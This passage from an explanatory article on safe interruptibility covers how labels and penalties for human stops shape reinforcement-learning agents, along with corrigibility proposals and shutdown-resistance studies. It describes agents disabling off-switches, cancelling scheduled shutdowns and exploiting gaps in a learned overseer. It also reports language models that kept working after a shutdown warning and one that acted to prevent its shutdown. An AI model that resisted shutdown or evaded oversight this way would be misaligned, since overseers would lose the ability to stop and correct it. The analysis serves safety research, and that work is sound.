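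The operator took over only when the hand was about to drop something or leave its workspace. As in the ramp problem, the overseer prevents many of the failures the critic would need to learn from, so the predicted takeovers serve as a warning instead. With the pedal disabled, the trained hand picked up a LEGO piece in 29 of 30 attempts, compared with 23 for a version without the world model. It completed a three-stage drawer task in 17 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for the other version. Each result comes from one training run and one operator. Because the penalty covers only one step ahead, it does little to encourage long detours around a takeover, but it also gives little warning of danger several steps away.

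In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) don't penalise takeovers. Their robot gets a reward of 10 for the step that finishes the task and −0.05 for each of the others. The human's actions limit how far the policy may stray from what a person would do, and the limit is looser in states where people act inconsistently. The method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time an established alternative took. It requires an overseer to demonstrate what the robot should do instead, and an emergency stop doesn't include a demonstration.

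| Method | What it penalises | How it records the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues | the blocked action | play continues |
| Luo and colleagues | the agent's last action before the intervention | the episode continues |
| Wu and colleagues | the first human-controlled step | the episode continues |
| Pronovost and colleagues | the step that triggers the stop | truncated |
| Yin and colleagues | actions likely to lead to a takeover, in the policy update only | the episode continues, with real endings predicted separately |
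| Zhao and colleagues | nothing | the episode continues, with human steps marked by their own flag |

None of these methods relies on a terminal label to learn from an intervention, whereas Tennenholtz and colleagues' treatment of passengers who end a trip does.

### When a penalty brings the button back

An explicit penalty is easier to control than a hidden one, but it creates the same kind of incentive. In the corridor, with half of the arrivals at C stopped and labelled as truncated, going straight is worth 9 − 0.5e. The detour over the button that disables the stops is worth 8.1, so the robot presses the button once e exceeds 1.8.

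At other stop rates p, the robot will press the button if the penalty exceeds 0.9/p. This threshold is 18 if the overseer stops 5% of arrivals but only 0.9 if the overseer stops all of them, so large penalties need care. In one comparison, Saunders and colleagues let the agent cause catastrophes but set the penalty above the most it could earn in an episode, so that a catastrophe would never be worthwhile. Under the same rule, the corridor penalty would be above 10, and the robot would press the button at any stop rate above 9%.

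Choosing the penalty carefully doesn't always help. Suppose the overseer stops the robot for driving too fast and never stops a slow robot, but driving slowly takes two extra steps. The slow route is worth 7.29. A penalty above 3.42 makes it better than driving fast, as the overseer intended. But using the button to disable the overseer is still worth 8.1, so no penalty makes driving slowly the robot's best option. The penalty lowers the value of being stopped, so the robot avoids stops in whichever way is worth the most, whether that is driving better or disabling the overseer.

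The overseer can change this by also watching the button. If half of the robot's moves towards the button also lead to a stop with the same penalty, the detour is worth 8.1 − 0.5e, which is always less than the value of going straight. A penalty above 3.42 then makes the robot slow down. Putting the button out of reach has the same effect.

A trained agent may also find gaps in the supervision that nobody knew about. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment because it then replays an easy level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent learned to go to the top right corner and wait for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker apparently didn't recognise the danger in that unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent. After Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled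 frames and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell by a factor of 20. The game's own reward drove this behaviour, so it isn't a clean test of penalties, but it shows that an agent can find a weakness in its overseer by trial and error even when it has no button to press.

### A lander that never lands

Even when nobody can disable the stops, an agent that avoids them may still fail at its task. Pronovost and colleagues had a simulated overseer stop a lunar lander whenever it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. This met the overseer's requirement, and the agent received no reward for landing.

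They describe the problem geometrically. Each policy has a pattern of states and actions it visits, and the patterns of the policies with the fewest stops form one face of the set of all possible patterns. If the overseer steps in at every departure from the best behaviour, the face shrinks to a single point, and avoiding stops is enough to learn that behaviour. If the overseer objects to only one bad action, the face is large and includes many useless policies. They also prove that no fixed rule for choosing among the remaining policies is right for every task, because the stops don't contain the missing information.

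Their method, residual intervention fine-tuning (RIFT), gets that information from its starting policy, because it also penalises drifting from that policy. Under the same rule about fast descents, RIFT learned to land. When the researchers tightened the rule to cover some of the expert's landings, the lander learned to descend more slowly than in any demonstration, and sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

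The difference was larger when the overseer reacted late. When the simulated expert stopped it promptly, the penalty-only agent (the paper's version of RLIF) landed successfully 62% of the time. When stops came 32 steps late, it succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 99% for RIFT. A late penalty applies to whatever the agent is doing by then, and if the agent can't observe that a stop is pending, its critic can't easily connect the penalty to the earlier mistake.

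This comparison puts RLIF at some disadvantage, because the overseer here only stopped the lander, whereas Luo and colleagues' experts could take control and contribute useful data. RIFT also depends on its starting policy. When the researchers started it from a policy that was trained only on the stop penalty and landed nearly half the time, fine-tuning barely changed the success rate. The experiments used only simulated overseers.

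The anchor to a starting policy would also do little to protect an off-switch. Suppose the starting policy presses the button once in a million opportunities. With the weight of 0.001 that the researchers used for Lunar Lander, switching to pressing it every time costs about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014. Avoiding a 50% chance of a stop saves 0.5. (This is for a single choice between discrete actions. Their agents had continuous controls and no button.)

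### Labels for mixed cases

The choice between truncation and termination depends on whether the task would have continued if nobody had stepped in. The penalty depends on whether the overseer was expressing disapproval that the reward doesn't already include. These labels follow from those two questions and aren't an established standard.

| Reason for the stop | Label | Penalty for the stop |
|---|---|---|
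| harm was about to happen | truncated | yes |
| damage had happened, but work could continue | truncated | no, charge for the damage |
| damage had made further work impossible | terminal | no, charge for the damage |
| the task was finished | terminal | no |
| routine maintenance | truncated | no |
| false alarm | truncated | no |

The reward should include a penalty for real damage whether or not anyone saw it. If breaking a shelf carries a penalty of 5 and being stopped adds another 3, the agent loses 8 when the overseer sees it break a shelf and only 5 otherwise, so it can learn to prefer breaking shelves out of sight. If the damage is discovered only later, the penalty should still be applied to the step that caused it.

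An episode in which the task was finished should be labelled as terminated even if a person ended it, because no further reward was available. But if the operator stopped a robot that had sorted enough boxes for the day and could have received more reward by continuing, the episode should be labelled as truncated.

Routine maintenance is unrelated to the robot's behaviour, so the stop should be neutral. The exception is a scheduled shutdown that the robot is supposed to prepare for. That shutdown needs a terminal label, and the robot's inputs need to include the remaining time, as with a time limit that is part of the task.

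A false alarm should carry no penalty, but often nobody knows it was false until someone reviews it. With a replay buffer, a reviewer can set the penalty to zero afterwards, and the correction applies the next time the code samples that step. PPO will usually have used and discarded the data by then, so the programmer has to delay the update until the review or accept that the agent will sometimes be penalised for the overseer's mistakes.

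## How far the rule reaches

If the critic is accurate, labeling an interruption as truncation removes one reason for an agent to avoid its overseer, the hidden penalty in the learned values. The label does not change the reward, the layout of the workplace or what the agent knows from other sources, and any of these can still lead the agent to interfere with an interruption.

### A button on the shortest route

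The corridor robot has so far left the button alone because pressing it takes an extra step. Suppose someone moves the button onto the direct route to C, so that the robot presses it on the way and avoiding it takes an extra step. With truncated labels, the direct route is worth 9 and the detour 8.1, however often the overseer steps in. The robot therefore disables the stops on every trip. It would take the same route without an overseer, and the label is designed to preserve that behaviour.

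The designer could add a penalty for pressing the button. With truncated labels, any penalty above 0.9 makes the robot take the long way round. With terminal labels and half of the arrivals at C stopped, the penalty would have to exceed 4.95, because pressing the button would also save the robot from losing its future reward. Labeling interruptions as truncation therefore reduces the penalty needed to protect the off-switch, but doesn't protect it on its own.

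Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* against relying on such penalties, because an agent that gains from evading its programmers will look for a way that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. This objection has less force here, since the robot with truncated labels gains only a saved step by disabling the stops. It would have reason to disable them another way only if that also shortened its route.

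### What *Corrigibility* asks for

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system must tolerate or assist attempts to change it or shut it down, and it must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control when it builds new systems or modifies itself. They list five requirements for the simpler case of a shutdown button, and labeling an interruption as truncation only partly meets them.

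| Requirement | With a truncated label |
|---|---|
| shut down when someone presses the button | not taught |
| no incentive to prevent the press | met, if the values are accurate |
| no incentive to cause the press | met, if the values are accurate |
| build only helpers and successors that also obey shutdown | not taught |
| otherwise pursue the normal goal | met |

The first requirement matters when a stop needs the agent's cooperation. Suppose the overseer asks the robot to switch itself off at C instead of cutting its power. Going forward is worth 10. If the code records the self-shutdown as a truncation with C as the successor state, the target for shutting down is 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the code records it as a termination, the target is 0. Both are below 10, so the robot goes forward either way, and the designer has to reward obedience separately. Soares and colleagues prove that a fixed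 reward for shutting down is hard to set. If it is too low, the agent will give up some reward to keep the shutdown button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the agent will give up some reward to get the button pressed.

They then try a reward that adjusts itself, much like Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation. The agent pursues its normal goal, U_N, unless someone presses the button. After a press, it pursues a shutdown goal, U_S, and receives a correction:

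f = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

This agent won't give up any utility to change the chance of a button press, but it also won't give up any to keep its shutdown working. Suppose it is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Leaving out the code that halts the machines on command saves a small amount of effort, ε, and makes any later shutdown worse by δ. If someone then presses the button, U_S is lower by δ, but f is higher by δ + ε. The agent's total utility is higher by ε, however large δ is, so it leaves the code out.

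A robot whose interruptions are labeled as truncations does the same for a simpler reason. If connecting a forklift to the stop signal takes one extra step, the job is worth 8.1 with the connection and 9 without it, so the robot skips the connection. Arbital's wiki entry *Utility indifference* sets a stronger goal, an AI that wants the switch to keep existing and working. In 2015 Soares and colleagues knew of no proposal that met all five requirements.

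Bootstrapping does avoid another flaw in their version. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent on heads and nothing on tails, so the agent expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected utility given no press is 10. The correction gives the agent the same amount after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

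A critic values the state that the agent reached, including how the coin landed. Ignoring discounting, a toss that lands tails and ends in a stop therefore has a target of 0, provided the critic has learned the value of tails from tosses that nobody stopped. The average stays at 5, so building the arm would be wasted effort. Deleting the stopped episodes would bring the flaw back, because only heads would remain in the data.

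### Preparing for a scheduled stop

An agent that ignores interruptions won't prepare for a scheduled one, such as a nightly shutdown at two o'clock. Orseau and Armstrong write that scheduled interruptions may need "a completely different solution".

Suppose a robot is carrying a box and is two steps from delivering it, for a reward of 10 on the second step. It can see a clock, and the power will go off after its next step. If it is still holding the box then, the box will fall and break, for a reward of −5. The robot can carry on, put the box down, or use the step to cancel the shutdown. Picking the box up again would take another step. As before, γ is 0.9.

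| | Truncated, damage left out | Truncated, damage charged | Terminal, damage charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| carry on | 9 | 4 | −5 |
| put the box down | 7.29 | 7.29 | 0 |
| cancel the shutdown | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

If the programmer treats the damage as part of the stop and leaves it out of the reward, the robot carries on and breaks a box every night. Penalizing the damage makes putting the box down better than carrying on, under either label. But cancelling the shutdown is then better than putting the box down, by 0.81 with a truncated label and by 8.1 with a terminal one. Any loss that the robot expects from a stop gives it some reason to cancel the stop, so the operator should put the timer out of its reach.

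The terminal label has one advantage. It teaches the robot that work left unfinished at two o'clock brings no reward, which gives it a reason to choose a job it can finish in time. With the truncation label, the robot will start a long job at five to two as readily as at noon.

If the robot resumes in the morning where it left off, the programmer doesn't need to end the episode. The code can record the night as an ordinary transition, with the morning's state as the successor. A broken box then lowers the value of that state, while a box on the floor lowers it only slightly.

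### Choosing between trained policies

Developers usually save copies of a policy during training, called checkpoints, and try several learning rates and random seeds. They then keep the version with the highest average return. If that average includes interrupted episodes and counts only the reward earned before each interruption, this selection brings back the penalty for interruption that the truncated label removed.

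Suppose 20 training runs in the original corridor all use truncated labels. Nineteen produce a robot that goes straight. In the twentieth, a lagging critic led the robot to take the detour over the button, and it kept doing so. The developer tests each robot on 100 trips, with the overseer stopping half of the arrivals at C. The straight robots average about 4.5, give or take 0.45, while the detour robot gets 8.1 on every trip. The developer will almost certainly pick the detour robot, which disables the stops. Testing favors that robot once the overseer stops more than about 10% of arrivals, the same threshold as with a terminal label.

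No experiment seems to have tested this kind of selection, but its effect follows from Langlois and Everitt's proof about methods that use only a policy's total reward. Their evolution strategy learned to disable the off-switch. Picking one of 20 finished robots is a weaker form of the same process, because the developer can only choose a behaviour that some run has already produced. An evolution strategy can build up a behaviour over many small selections, including one that no single run would have produced.

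Testing the candidates without an overseer removes the problem, since the straight robots then score 9. Pronovost and colleagues tested their lunar landers that way. If unsupervised tests are too dangerous, the developer can add an estimate of the remaining value to each stopped run. The same critic should estimate this value for every candidate. Otherwise, a robot whose own critic values C at 20 would get 18 for each stop and would win by being stopped. Averaging only the unstopped runs has the same bias as deleting interrupted episodes from training.

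### Planners that model shutdown

Some agents, called planners, predict the consequences of their options instead of relying on stored values. If a planner's model includes the fact that a robot without power earns nothing, the planner will choose the detour over the button, as it would with terminal labels. Correct flags keep stops out of a continuation predictor, as described above, but the planner may learn about shutdown in other ways. For example, a model that predicts camera images could learn from footage of other robots that a machine stops moving after someone unplugs it.

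Orseau and Armstrong's idealised agent is also a planner. It goes through a list of possible environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its observations. In their theorem, an interruption is a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, so the agent can explain its history without an environment that includes interruptions. But a real robot can see the operator walking towards the switch, and a good model of its surroundings would predict the interruption. To stay neutral, a robot that plans with such a model has to apply the bootstrapping rule inside its own calculations and value each imagined stop as if the robot had carried on.

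A planner that represents shutdown may also seek it. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an earlier model by Martin and colleagues in which an agent goes as soon as it can to a "death" state that it can't leave. A planner avoids such a state if it expects more reward elsewhere and seeks it if it expects less, just as the corridor robot's behaviour depended on the sign of V(C).

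An agent may also meet a form of shutdown that never occurred in training. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) proves a bound for this case, assuming that training leaves the agent with some reward function that fits everything it saw, and that all such functions are equally likely. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or move to another state that it can return to repeatedly. If shutting down is the best choice under one function, the shutdown state must have a higher reward than the other state. Swapping the two rewards gives a second function that fits the training data just as well and makes shutting down a mistake. Shutdown is therefore the best choice under at most half of these functions. With nine such recurring states, it is the best choice under at most one in ten.

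Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption that all the functions are equally likely. He writes that an agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake probably won't steal an albino snake either, even if it has never seen one. Similarly, an agent that has learned to honour shutdown requests may honour a new kind. This is a convincing objection to the theorem, but it gives little reason to expect the same of an agent whose only preparation was having its interruptions recorded as truncations. That agent has learned to ignore stops, so it has no learned obedience to carry over to a new kind of request.

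### Language models that already know about shutdown

A language model learns about shutdown from text before reinforcement learning begins. If it is told to solve ten problems, it can work out that a shutdown after the fifth will leave five unsolved. It didn't need an end-of-episode flag to learn this, so relabelling its stopped runs won't remove the knowledge.

Thorstad describes the most comprehensive test he knows of, a 2026 study by Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen leading models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it still answered further problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

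How often the models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

The models may have been trying to stay switched on, or they may have had two conflicting instructions and followed the one about the task. Thorstad reports a 2025 follow-up in which Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a more capable system. The second result is better evidence against a drive for self-preservation, since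 the threat of replacement should have made such a drive stronger.

Thorstad gives three further reasons for caution. The models' actions wouldn't have caused significant harm, the study used a single task, and most of the resistance came from one model, Grok 4. The last point holds only for runs with an instruction to comply, since all three models resisted most of the time without one. Even if conflicting instructions explain all of the resistance, the conflict matters in practice. An operator in a hurry may not phrase a shutdown request carefully, and the rates suggest that the wording can determine whether the model complies.

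Thorstad also discusses a 2025 test by Lynch and colleagues, in which Claude 4 had access to a fictional company's emails and could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon. The model acted to prevent the shutdown. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that future systems would resist when doing so would cause a catastrophe.

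As Thorstad describes them, these experiments varied the situation or the prompt but not the training. *ShutdownMod* also tests models that have finished training. The results therefore can't show whether the tendency comes from text about shutdown, rewards for finished tasks, or zero scores for runs that somebody stopped. To separate these causes, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, score stopped runs differently for each copy, and give both the same shutdown test.

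### Rewarding a random choice of run length

One research programme trains directly for behaviour around shutdown, starting from a theorem Thornley published in 2024. According to Thorstad, Thornley proves under six assumptions that an agent that prefers to carry on will prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers shutdown will press it itself. Indifference methods try to make the two outcomes equally valuable. Thornley instead proposes agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length, so they never compare a short run with a long one.

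Thornley and colleagues train this with a reward called DReST, short for "Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories", which shrinks when the agent keeps choosing episodes of the same length. In a simplified example, an agent has ten episodes and can make each one short or long. Each episode gives a reward of 1 if the agent does as well as that length allows, multiplied by 0.9 for every earlier episode of the same length. Ten long episodes give a total reward of about 6.5, while five of each give about 8.2. If the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it does best by choosing at random.

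The researchers measure two things. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l)

With two lengths, this is 1 when the agent chooses each half the time and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects in a grid, divided by the maximum possible for a run of that length and averaged over the lengths it chooses.

Thornley and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents in small grids and found that they learned to be both useful and neutral. They call this "initial evidence" for more advanced agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to deep reinforcement learning and to language models. They also gave four language models a new kind of test in which they could give something up to influence when shutdown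 occurred. According to the researchers' summary, the models did this 5 to 20 percentage points less often than models trained with a conventional reward. The difference was 17 to 27 points when there was little to gain from influencing the shutdown.

Unlike the tests of finished models, this comparison varied the training reward, so it shows that training can change how a language model responds to shutdown. It doesn't show that ordinary training caused the original resistance. The effect was also weaker in the main test than in the one with little at stake. This is a concern because a real agent would have the most reason to interfere when it had a lot to gain.

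In theory, the method handles the scheduled shutdown better than either label does. An agent that does its best within each run length would put the box down before the power went off. It would have no preference for a longer run, so it wouldn't use any resources to cancel the shutdown. Cullen and colleagues' grids and questions don't test this case.

Thorstad's main objection is that neutrality reduces performance. Suppose a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, yet it gets the highest possible score for usefulness. An ordinary agent would take the long run and collect 100. The loss has no upper limit, because the neutral agent keeps choosing at random however many coins the long run offers. As Thorstad notes, Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from everyday usefulness.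 In the warehouse, a neutral robot might abandon a two-hour unloading job half the time if it could choose a five-minute one instead.

The method also leaves the off-switch unprotected. Thornley and colleagues argue that a neutral agent won't use resources to shift the odds between short and long runs. If so, it won't use them to repair a broken switch either. If disabling the switch takes no resources, the agent could still disable it some of the time, because it chooses between run lengths at random. And if the agent can sell the switch for scrap, it has a reason to remove it, because it would gain one more coin in a run of any length.
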